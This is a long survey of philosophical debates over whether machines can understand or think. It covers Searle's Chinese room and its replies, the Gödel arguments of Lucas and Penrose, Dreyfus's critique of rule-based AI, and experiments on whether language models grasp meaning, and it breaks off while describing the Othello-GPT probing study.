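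The man's failure to understand Chinese does not show that no part of him understands it, because a part of a person can do something that the whole person cannot. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve one if asked. Block and the philosopher David Cole have suggested that a man who memorised the rulebook would resemble a case of multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head. Searle had considered a version of this and found it incredible. He wrote that the English "subsystem" knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But this describes what the English speaker notices, and Searle's critics deny that the English speaker can tell whether the Chinese subsystem understands.

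Searle made a stronger argument when he asked why anyone should believe in the second subsystem. The only evidence for it is the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are sufficient evidence of understanding. The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance does not prove that there is no understanding in the room, but it gives no independent reason to think that there is any.

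Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, proposed a variant in 1980 that philosophers now call the virtual mind reply. On this view, running the program may create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the room, much as a games console creates characters whose abilities are not the console's own. Cole developed the idea by imagining that someone asks in Chinese how tall the speaker is, or what he had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle. One program might even give answers in Chinese and in Korean that seem to come from two people with different memories, each of whom denies knowing the other's language, and a single mind could not be both people.

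Cole's examples make it likely that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is not Searle. They do not show that anyone does, since a character in a novel can also have details such as a height and a breakfast without understanding anything. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's own awareness. But this does not prove that it is impossible, and the thought experiment does not refute strong AI if its supporters claim only that the right program would create a mind somewhere.

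### Robots and simulated brains

Other critics concede that the room does not understand Chinese but argue that a different machine could. Those who make the robot reply would put the computer in a body with cameras and limbs. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, held or eaten one, and on this view a robot could learn in the same way.

Searle pointed out that this reply abandons strong AI as he had defined it, because it makes understanding depend on something besides the program. He also thought it failed. He imagined the man inside the robot, with some of the Chinese symbols coming from its camera and others driving its legs. The man would not know this, and the camera would only give him more symbols to handle.

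The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that a program is not enough by itself, but held that a computer with the right causal connections to the world could have beliefs about it. A man shuffling paper in a robot's head may be the wrong kind of connection, he argued, but that does not show that every kind is wrong. His reply draws on theories in which an inner state represents kiwis, for example, if it is connected in the right way to the presence of kiwis. If such a theory is true, some robots could mean what they say, even if a man inside them could not tell what the symbols meant. The weakness of the reply, as Fodor admitted, is that nobody knows which connections are the right ones.

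The brain-simulator reply supposes that the program reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. If the simulation does not understand the story, it is hard to see why the speaker does. In response, Searle imagined the man operating a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse, a junction between neurons. The man looks up which taps to turn, and after all the right "firings" the Chinese answers come out. Searle wrote that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of firing without the brain's power to produce understanding.

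This answer rests only on the intuition that plumbing cannot think. In the original argument, the man in the room could report that he understood nothing, but no one can get such a report from the pipes.

Searle conceded more when critics combined the replies by imagining a robot that has a simulated brain and behaves just like a person. He agreed that we would find it "irresistible" to attribute a mind to such a robot, as we do to dogs and apes, but he thought we would stop if we learned that a formal program produced its behaviour.

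### Other minds, speed and scale

We judge whether other people understand Chinese by what they say and do, and supporters of the other-minds reply conclude that we should judge a computer by the same standard. Searle dismissed this in a few lines, writing that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

That answers the objection as he stated it but leaves a difficulty about evolution. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, selection could not have favoured understanding, and it is unclear why we have any. Searle's defenders can point out that evolution uses the means available. Feathered wings evolved because they let birds fly, although aircraft fly without feathers. Understanding could likewise be how brains produce intelligent behaviour, even if there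 are other ways to produce it.

Many critics instead question the intuition that the room understands nothing. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle's reasoning to that of a man who waves a magnet in a dark room to test Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The moving magnet produces such waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for the eye to detect. The man sees no light and wrongly concludes that the theory is false. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, because they thought it used the wrong kind of computation, but they denied that anyone could learn this by imagining the room.

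The scale of the task makes their warning more serious, because readers who picture someone leafing through a manual are imagining far too little work. The man in the room could in principle run a language model by hand, since the work consists mainly of multiplying and adding. But a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion such steps for each piece of a word. At one step per second, without sleep, he would take more than 6,000 years to produce that piece.

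The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew the stronger conclusion that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly cannot look after itself. But Searle's question was about understanding, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. The Churchlands' more modest point is better, although nobody has an instrument that detects understanding, as physicists do for slow electromagnetic waves.

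### Block's nation of China

Two years before Searle's paper, Block published a thought experiment against functionalism that used many people instead of one. He imagined giving every citizen of China a list of phone numbers. At a set time, some citizens call the numbers on their lists, and anyone whose phone rings then calls the numbers on their own list. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. The lists are arranged so that the calls follow the same pattern as the firing of neurons in a person in pain.

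If functionalism is true, the nation as a whole should now be in pain, even if every citizen is comfortable. Block found this hard to believe. He was mainly concerned with the felt quality of experience, whereas Searle was concerned with meaning, and one can exist without the other. Block was among the first to press the systems reply against Searle.

Some functionalists reply that the description must go down to the level of neurons, because one in terms of larger units, such as whole offices of people, may leave out what matters. This does not help with Block's nation, which already copies individual neurons. Cole offers a better reply, which reverses the intuition. If each of your neurons were conscious, it would know about the chemicals that wash over it and would wrongly dismiss as incredible the idea that all this activity adds up to a person who understands English.

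In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), Kim separates the logic of Block's case from its intuitive appeal. Whether a system could have the right organisation but no experience does not depend on what it is made of. People find it obvious that the nation feels nothing because they picture a billion people with radios or telephones, and this intuition often weakens when the same organisation runs on a fast chip. Block has continued to argue that consciousness involves more than function, and in January 2026 he discussed whether only "meat machines" can be conscious on the podcast Mindscape.

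### Causal powers and biological naturalism

Searle thought that brains cause understanding through their particular chemistry and structure, as other organs cause digestion or lactation. To understand, a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and he argued that a program does not supply them. He wrote that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched or a simulation of photosynthesis to make sugar, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

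The comparison with rain does not hold for every simulation. In the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a commenter points out that a simulated calculator really does add. Chalmers's general rule is that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how a system's parts are organised. Adding meets this condition, but being wet does not. Searle needed to show that understanding is like wetness in this respect, but he never identified the causal powers he thought programs lacked.

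Searle's emphasis also shifted toward consciousness over time. The 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing, but by 2010 he described its conclusion as being about "consciousness or intentionality". Present-day supporters of his positive view, known as biological naturalism, mostly write about consciousness, by which they mean having experiences at all. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* describes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's work as the fullest recent case for the view.

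In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth defends the idea that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He is more specific than Searle about what a computer leaves out. In computation as Turing defined it, only the order of the steps matters, not how long each one takes. Brains also depend on fine timing, continuous electromagnetic fields, chemicals that diffuse freely between cells, and metabolism. A digital computer can approximate some of these processes but generally cannot reproduce them exactly. Seth thinks conscious machines become more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, and he does not rule them out.

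These facts show that brains do more than compute, but they don't show that consciousness depends on the extra processes. Seth allows that some aspects of the mind may be computational and others not. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes the approach but objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If they aren't, they cannot show that life is necessary for consciousness. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and to surprising abilities in very simple systems. It concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what a conscious system can be made of.

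### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument against biological naturalism is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain with chips, one at a time, until only chips remain. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did, so the rest of her brain carries on as before and she converses as she did before.

If programmed chips cannot understand, she must have lost her understanding of Chinese at some point. She may have lost it suddenly, when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, but it is hard to see why one cell out of billions should matter so much. Or it may have faded gradually while she went on insisting, in fluent Chinese, that nothing had changed. Zenon Pylyshyn raised this second possibility with Searle in 1980, saying that her words would become "certain noises that circuits caused you to make". Chalmers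 later used cases of this kind to argue that if small steps like these turn one system into another, the two are unlikely to differ in something as basic as having experience.

A biological naturalist can object to the first step. O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* cites Seth's point that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism too. A chip that only passed on signals would not do everything the neuron did, so the woman's behaviour might change after all. A perfect substitute might have to be something close to a living cell.

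This objection is a good reason to doubt that the operation is possible with ordinary chips. It does not support Searle's original position, because he allowed that a program could copy every firing in the brain and still denied that it would understand. The replacement argument also gives little support to the claim that language models understand, because it concerns systems that keep the organisation of a human brain, and language models were not built by copying that organisation.

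### No limit on what machines can do

Searle's argument places no ceiling on performance, since he stipulated that the room's answers were perfect. It is therefore no evidence against a forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain date. (His Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus did argue that there were things computers could not do, on other grounds.)

Searle accepted that a man-made machine could think if it duplicated the relevant causes, and he thought that whether other chemistry could do this was an empirical question. When critics suggested that engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal powers the brain has, he said that he had no objection. He was arguing against the thesis that the right program is enough for thought. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, notes that Searle confined his doubts to standard 20th-century computer architectures, and that no well-known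 argument aims to rule out consciousness in every possible kind of AI.

### Language models in the room

As late as 2001, Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because a program that could converse so well was science fiction. Language models have removed that objection, but they differ from Schank's program in a way that may matter. Schank's team wrote its restaurant script by hand, whereas the rules a language model follows emerge from training.

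Kim argues that the Chinese room is persuasive because readers picture a fixed rulebook, written in advance, in which "mountain" and "river" are unrelated marks. In a trained network, related words have related internal representations, and experiments suggest that some of these mirror the structure of the world. Kim concludes that the rulebook picture no longer supports the intuition behind the argument, so anyone who applies the argument to language models must defend it afresh. Kim does not claim that this refutes Searle.

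A trained network is still a program in Searle's sense. He aimed the argument at "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena" and said it made no difference which formal rules the man followed. Seth likewise treats conventional AI as Turing computation, whether or not it uses neural networks. If the man's book contained the trained numbers, he could do the arithmetic without learning a word of Chinese. None of Searle's premises concerns who or what produced the rules. But training does strengthen the systems reply, because a book with so much structure is a better candidate for understanding than a list of stock answers. It could also matter to followers of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a state has genuine content only if it has the right history of learning or natural selection. A trained network might have such a history, unlike Schank's script.

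Some recent writers extend Searle's conclusion to language models. In 1990, Stevan Harnad described a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every entry leads only to more Chinese. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning in 2020 to systems that learn from text alone, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, uses a new thought experiment to reach a similar conclusion, that language models cannot tie words to definite concepts. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that meaningful speech requires intentions of the right kind, which language models cannot plausibly have. Readers can still gain true beliefs from the output, much as they can learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no intentions.

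Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* declares Searle's argument dead. A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, like coordinates on a map. On a simple map with one axis for deadliness and another for speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). Real models use thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings lie close together. Nonzero argues that this is a kind of semantics, and that models that process images also connect the word "apple" to apples.

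The map alone does not solve the problem of Harnad's dictionary, because it relates words only to other words. Images are a better answer, but Searle had already considered cameras in his response to the robot reply, and would say that a picture reaches the program as more numbers. Whether that matters depends on the theory of meaning. A model with a camera may have part of what it needs if the right causal connection to apples is enough, but the camera adds nothing if meaning requires something only a conscious mind can supply. Searle's argument has therefore not been refuted, but critics can no longer take for granted that a model has no semantics.

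Emma Borg took a position between the two camps in 2025, arguing that a model's sentences do have meaning because they belong to a language that people already use. According to Kim, she added that it may still make no sense to say that the model understands them. Kim proposes dividing the question into three: how far a system's internal states reflect the structure of the world, how far it has access to those states, and whether it has experiences. The man in the room has experiences, but the rulebook gives him neither of the first two for Chinese. Language models may have the first two to some degree, but nobody knows whether they have experiences.

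In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) argues that AI can fail permanently only if some essential part of cognition cannot be computed, and that no generally accepted argument shows that any part is uncomputable, except possibly felt experience. He doubts that present language models are intelligent, but thinks this matters less than whether people treat them as if they were. Searle could accept that every cognitive task is computable and still deny that computing it amounts to understanding.

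Asking language models whether they understand language does not settle the question. In 2024 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's contributor questioned ChatGPT and got the answer that it understood English words. A few questions later, the answer was that Searle's argument applied to it and that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense".

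## Arguments from Gödel's theorem and from the human body

John Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus, unlike Searle, argued that computers cannot match everything people do. Their claims are about ability as well as understanding, so machines' achievements can be evidence against those claims. Lucas and Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic, and Dreyfus from the way people acquire skills and use their bodies.

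### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Both are so precise that a computer can check whether a supposed proof follows the rules. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that such systems leave gaps. His first incompleteness theorem, as the logician J. Barkley Rosser later strengthened it, covers every formal system that meets two conditions:

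- It is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- It contains the basic arithmetic of whole numbers, including addition and multiplication.

In every such system there is an arithmetical statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

Gödel gave each formula and proof in a formal system a number, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He then constructed a formula, now called the system's Gödel sentence, which means in effect that no number encodes a proof of this formula. If the system proved the sentence, it could also prove that a proof exists, which is the sentence's negation. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the sentence, and the sentence is true because it means that no such proof exists.

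The result holds only for consistent systems. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every formula, including its own Gödel sentence, which is then false. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that the human mind is not a machine. His argument runs as follows:

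1. A machine works from fixed assumptions by fixed rules, so the arithmetical truths it can produce match the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that models the mind must be consistent and able to do arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot.
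6. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so the mind is not a machine.

Lucas argued that adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms does not solve the problem, because it makes a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Even a machine that added such sentences endlessly would do so by some finite rule, he argued, and a mind that took the rule into account could find a sentence that the machine could not prove.

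Lucas expected machines to outdo people in nearly every other respect, and he admitted that the question they cannot answer is rather trivial. Even if his argument is sound, a machine could do every office job better than a person and so count as an AGI under several definitions. He also allowed that a very complex machine might stop being predictable from its parts and answer Gödel's question correctly. In that case, he wrote, its builders would have created a mind, and it would no longer be a machine in his sense. His conclusion is therefore partly a matter of definition, because it does not rule out building such a thing.

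### Turing's earlier reply

Turing had answered this "mathematical objection" eleven years before Lucas's paper. He used a related result of his own about machines that answer yes-or-no questions. One can describe a second machine to any such machine and ask whether the second will ever answer "yes" to anything. For some descriptions, the first machine will answer wrongly or not at all.

Turing pointed out that nobody had proved people free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches one machine in an error has not beaten all machines, since another may be cleverer. Lucas replied that the question was whether any single machine could do everything a mind can, not whether minds are superior to machines.

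*The Mathematical Objection* (Copeland, 2008) quotes a 1948 report in which Turing limited the result to machines that must never give a wrong answer. This condition matters because a program that may change its answer can do more. Suppose a program has to determine whether some computation will run for ever. It outputs "yes" at once, then runs the computation and changes its output to "no" if the computation stops. Its final output is always right, so the answer is limit computable, though not computable. The program also ends up right about Gödel sentences, because a Gödel sentence is true exactly when a search for its proof would run for ever.

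Copeland also finds in Turing's letters the idea that a mind is a succession of machines, each with methods of proof that the previous one lacked. Lucas's argument would then show only that no single machine in the series is the whole mind. Lucas could answer that a fixed rule for producing the series would itself be a machine. But people also learn from teachers and their surroundings, and no rule inside a person's head determines what those will supply.

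### Knowing that a system is consistent

Most critics dispute the premise that a person can see that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel proved only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, Lucas must know that the machine is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this difficulty in 1960.

The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his system for arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction he had found in it. Anyone who had applied Lucas's method to Frege's system before then would have wrongly declared its Gödel sentence true.

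The philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out the consequences in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967). Suppose that I prove only truths, and consider three claims about some machine:

- I can prove that the machine does basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything the machine proves is something I can prove.
- The machine can prove everything I can.

Benacerraf showed that these claims cannot all be true. Lucas rejects the last one, but nothing in Gödel's work prevents us from rejecting one of the others instead. I might be a machine whose program is too complicated for me to recognise as mine. As Benacerraf put it, "If I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one." (A Turing machine is a mathematically idealised computer.)

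In his reply, *Satan stultified*, Lucas agreed that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics. He later said that other mathematicians, and even computers, could help him find the Gödel sentence of a complicated machine. But for the argument to work, he would also have to know that the machine is consistent.

### Whether people are consistent

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, which Gödel's theorem does not limit. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw one of the claims when they notice the conflict, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement.

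This is a good reason to think that people do not reason like a textbook inconsistent system, but it does not show that their reasoning is consistent. Someone can hold contradictory beliefs for years without noticing. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error only eleven years later. In a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, Putnam (1995) accepted that mathematicians correct their mistakes, but pointed out that a program can also revise its conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that do so.

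People may also have blind spots like the machine's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes a sentence that C. H. Whiteley devised in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Few people would conclude from this that Lucas has a different kind of mind from everyone else.

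### Penrose's two versions

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He stated it in terms of algorithms (fixed step-by-step procedures) and called an algorithm "sound" if it yields only truths.

1. Suppose that mathematicians establish truths by an algorithm that they know to be sound.
2. They can then see that its Gödel sentence is true.
3. The algorithm cannot yield that sentence, so it does not capture everything they can see.
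4. Mathematicians therefore do not rely on an algorithm that they know to be sound.
5. It is implausible that they rely on one whose soundness they could not know, because they accept a proof only if each step comes down to something obvious.
6. Mathematical understanding is therefore not algorithmic.

Penrose (1996) observed that none of the nine commentators he was answering disputed the fourth step. The fifth step is the weak one. Putnam imagined a program as long as the New York telephone book that simulates a mathematician's brain. Each of its proofs might consist of simple, obvious steps, even though nobody could understand the program well enough to know that it was sound. Mathematicians can demand clear proofs without understanding how their brains find them.

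*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a new argument, which does not require anyone to inspect the program:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof available to me. In short, "I am F".
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. If I add the statement "I am F", the larger system F′ is sound too.
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
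5. But I used only my own methods and the assumption that I am F, and F′ contains both. So F′ can prove the sentence after all.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F is.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considered this argument much better than the earlier versions, but he objected to the assumption that we know with certainty that we are sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he showed that this kind of certainty leads to a contradiction by itself. His argument concerns a thinker who can do arithmetic, knows what she believes, and is certain that her beliefs contain no contradiction. Logicians can construct a sentence that means "I do not believe this sentence". She works out that believing it would lead her into contradiction, and concludes that she does not believe it. But that is what the sentence means, so she now believes it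 and has contradicted herself. The reasoning does not depend on her being a computer, so Chalmers blamed the contradiction on her certainty.

Penrose replied that the problem disappears if the beliefs are only about whether particular computations ever stop, because Chalmers's sentence is not a claim of that kind. He described an imaginary reasoner that is right about every such computation, which shows that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction. But Penrose stipulated that this reasoner was always right. He still needed to show that human mathematicians are equally reliable and can know that they are.

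Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no person could ever solve. He privately favoured the first option but recognised that his theorem did not establish it. Krajewski (2020) argues that Gödel's theorems imply instead that we cannot prove our own consistency.

### Penrose's physical hypothesis

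Penrose concluded that the brain does something no computer could even simulate. He looked for an explanation in a future theory combining quantum mechanics and gravity, and proposed that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The main physical objection is that heat and vibration quickly disrupt delicate quantum states. Stanley Klein argued that quantum effects would be hard to find in the activity that leads a neuron to fire, because the brain is warm and its proteins are "floppy". Chalmers added that it is no easier to see why quantum processes should produce experience than why computation should.

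Penrose's argument also faces a logical difficulty. He acknowledged that it works equally well against "oracle machines", hypothetical computers that can look up answers no ordinary computer could calculate. He called this "rather alarming" and suggested that the mind might not be equivalent to either kind of machine. Copeland doubts that this helps, because the same argument can be used against whatever system Penrose proposes instead.

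### What AI proofs show about the Gödel arguments

By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous open conjectures, but these proofs do not directly refute Lucas. A proof that a computer can check step by step is a derivation within a formal system, and Lucas agreed that machines can produce those. The proofs do not affect his premise that people can see the truth of a machine's Gödel sentence.

Language models cast doubt on his premise that a machine that models the mind must be consistent. They make false statements, contradict themselves and correct their answers, so their assertions are not the output of a consistent formal system. A model can also explain why the Gödel sentence of ordinary arithmetic is true, on the same grounds as a mathematician, because that sentence is constructed for arithmetic and not for the model's own program.

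The proofs most weaken Penrose's claim that mathematicians are very unlikely to rely on an algorithm that nobody can know to be sound. A network with billions of trained parameters is much like Putnam's telephone book. Nobody can certify that it is sound, and it does make mistakes, yet it finds proofs in which every step can be checked. This makes it much less implausible that mathematicians rely on such an algorithm, though it does not show that human brains work the same way.

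### Dreyfus's critique of rule-based AI

Dreyfus's objections came from studying AI research. According to Brey (2001), he was recruited through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Newell and Simon thought that minds and computers both work by manipulating symbols. Dreyfus concluded that their programs solved specific types of problem but gave no insight into intelligence.

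His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), identified three human abilities that such programs leave out:

- **Fringe consciousness** is awareness of things outside the focus of attention. A chess player senses that one area of the board is promising before working out any moves there.
- **Essence/accident discrimination** is the ability to tell what matters in a problem from what does not.
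- **Ambiguity tolerance** is the ability to understand a remark from its context without first eliminating every other possible meaning.

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and thought that programs could handle only the two that did not need these abilities. He thought progress on the other two would require "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example.

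In his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attributed the optimism of AI researchers to four assumptions:

- **Biological:** the brain processes information in separate steps, with neurons acting like on–off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information.
- **Epistemological:** formal rules can describe all intelligent behaviour, even if people do not consciously follow them.
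- **Ontological:** the world consists of separate facts, each of which can be stated independently of its context.

Dreyfus argued that skill depends on having a body and on a background of shared practices. People recognise a chair as something to sit on because their knees bend, they get tired, and they grew up among people who sit at tables. A programmer who tried to write all this down as rules would need further rules for applying each one, without end. Supporters of the robot reply to Searle hold that a body might give a machine understanding, whereas Dreyfus thought that a machine without a body would also lack ability.

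Turing had anticipated part of this in 1950. A driver can follow the rule of stopping at red and going at green, but that rule doesn't cover a fault that makes both lights appear at once. Turing agreed that no set of rules could cover every case, but denied that this shows people are not machines. He distinguished "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that govern a person's body. People may obey laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct.

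### Which of Dreyfus's predictions failed

Dreyfus may have described human chess players accurately, but he was wrong to think that a computer had to play as they do. He had belittled the chess programs of the early 1960s, and in 1967 he lost a game to MacHack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Deep Blue, which had nothing like fringe consciousness, later beat the world champion by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Dreyfus's critics in the 1960s were scathing. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the MIT researcher Seymour Papert accused him of reviving an "old game" of inventing curious arguments about AI.

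Dreyfus was largely right about common sense. He objected that a program using Schank's restaurant script could not work out whether the waitress walked forwards or backwards, or whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Nobody thinks to write such things down. From 1984 the Cyc project employed people to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and accumulated millions of statements without producing anything close to general intelligence. These failures count against the epistemological and ontological assumptions, at least as practical guides to building AI.

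### Networks that learn

Neural networks learn from examples, without anyone writing rules for the task. In a 1988 essay, the Dreyfus brothers contrasted this approach, which used statistics and took learning as its model of intelligence, with Newell and Simon's, which used logic and took problem solving as its model. The brothers were more sympathetic to networks, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs and a human-like body.

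The success of neural networks supports Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules. *Alchemy and AI* (Wollowski, 2024) lists four areas in which Dreyfus had seen AI stagnate: game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. Wollowski judged that networks had surpassed people in all but problem solving, and that pattern recognition underlay much of their success. Recent mathematical results make the exception for problem solving harder to defend.

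But networks also refute Dreyfus's broader conclusion about digital computers. They run on ordinary digital chips, and every step is arithmetic that follows a formal rule. In Turing's terms, a network can have laws of behaviour without having rules of conduct. Dreyfus was right that programmers could not write down what a skilled person knows, but wrong to infer that a digital computer could not acquire the skill. One could reply that networks are the brain-like computers he had in mind. Defending his 1965 prediction this way requires reading "computers of an entirely different sort" as a different kind of program, and dropping the claim that digital machines are the obstacle.

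### Bodies and robots

Language models also challenge Dreyfus's claim about the body. They translate and converse without having bodies, so a system does not need its own body to use language well. However, they learned from text written by people with bodies and may have indirectly picked up much of what those people learned by moving around, so their success does not show that language could have arisen without bodies.

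Robots provide evidence against another part of his argument, the claim that digital computers cannot acquire bodily skill. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and researchers have trained robots to fold laundry by showing them how. Neither example shows that anyone can write these skills down as rules, since much of the skill comes from training. The evidence from driving is stronger because the cars deal with strangers and unexpected events on public roads, while a robot that folds shirts in a laboratory may fail in an unfamiliar home.

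If computers lacked only manual skill, Dreyfus's argument would hold for plumbing and nursing, but a machine could still be an AGI under the many definitions that leave out physical work.

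## Experiments on whether language models grasp meaning

Searle's argument applies to every program, however it was made. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the narrower claim that a language model trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Researchers can test part of this claim by training a network on sequences of symbols and examining what it has learned.

### The octopus argument

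Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between a form and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Someone who understands "Open the window!" works out from the words what the speaker wants done to a real window. A system that learns only to predict text has access only to form, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn meaning.

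They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

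The octopus copes well with small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. The reply satisfies A only because she reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have no useful answer. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea.

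The octopus faces what Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, which is how a system that has access only to symbols can connect them to things in the world. Harnad's learner had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The octopus has more to learn from, because it sees how people use words in conversation, but Bender and Koller hold that no amount of such data is enough. They add that children do not learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and toddlers learn words best when an adult is attending to the same object as they are.

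The argument combines a definition with a prediction. If meaning is by definition a relation to something outside language, no discovery about the inside of a network can show that it has meaning. The prediction that the octopus would fail is easier to test. Current language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but they have advantages the octopus lacked. They learned from the writing of millions of people, including some who had encountered bears. Developers also train many of them on images and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from such data.

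Even plain text may contain some information about meaning. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has been trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub and must predict a new program's output. They think it would fail because its training data doesn't show programs being run. They concede that some of the code consists of tests that list inputs with the correct outputs, but reply that a model could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. A fairer experiment would train a network on form alone, on a subject simple enough for researchers to check everything the network might have learned.

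### A network trained only on moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs that lie in a line between it and another disc of the player's own colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on the position and colour of every disc.

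The network, Othello-GPT, was a small language model whose vocabulary was the 60 squares where a player can move. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it no information about the rules or the board, including which squares were neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

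They then tested whether the network represented the board internally. As a network processes an input, each layer produces numbers called activations. They used probes, small programs that learned to predict from these activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Simple probes, which could only add up weighted activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. More flexible probes were wrong on only 1.7% in the best layer. On an untrained network, the flexible probes were wrong about 26% of the time, so their accuracy came mostly from what Othello-GPT had learned.

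A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To test whether it did, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from white to black, and then let the network continue. If the network was using this information about the board, it should now predict moves that would be legal on the altered board.

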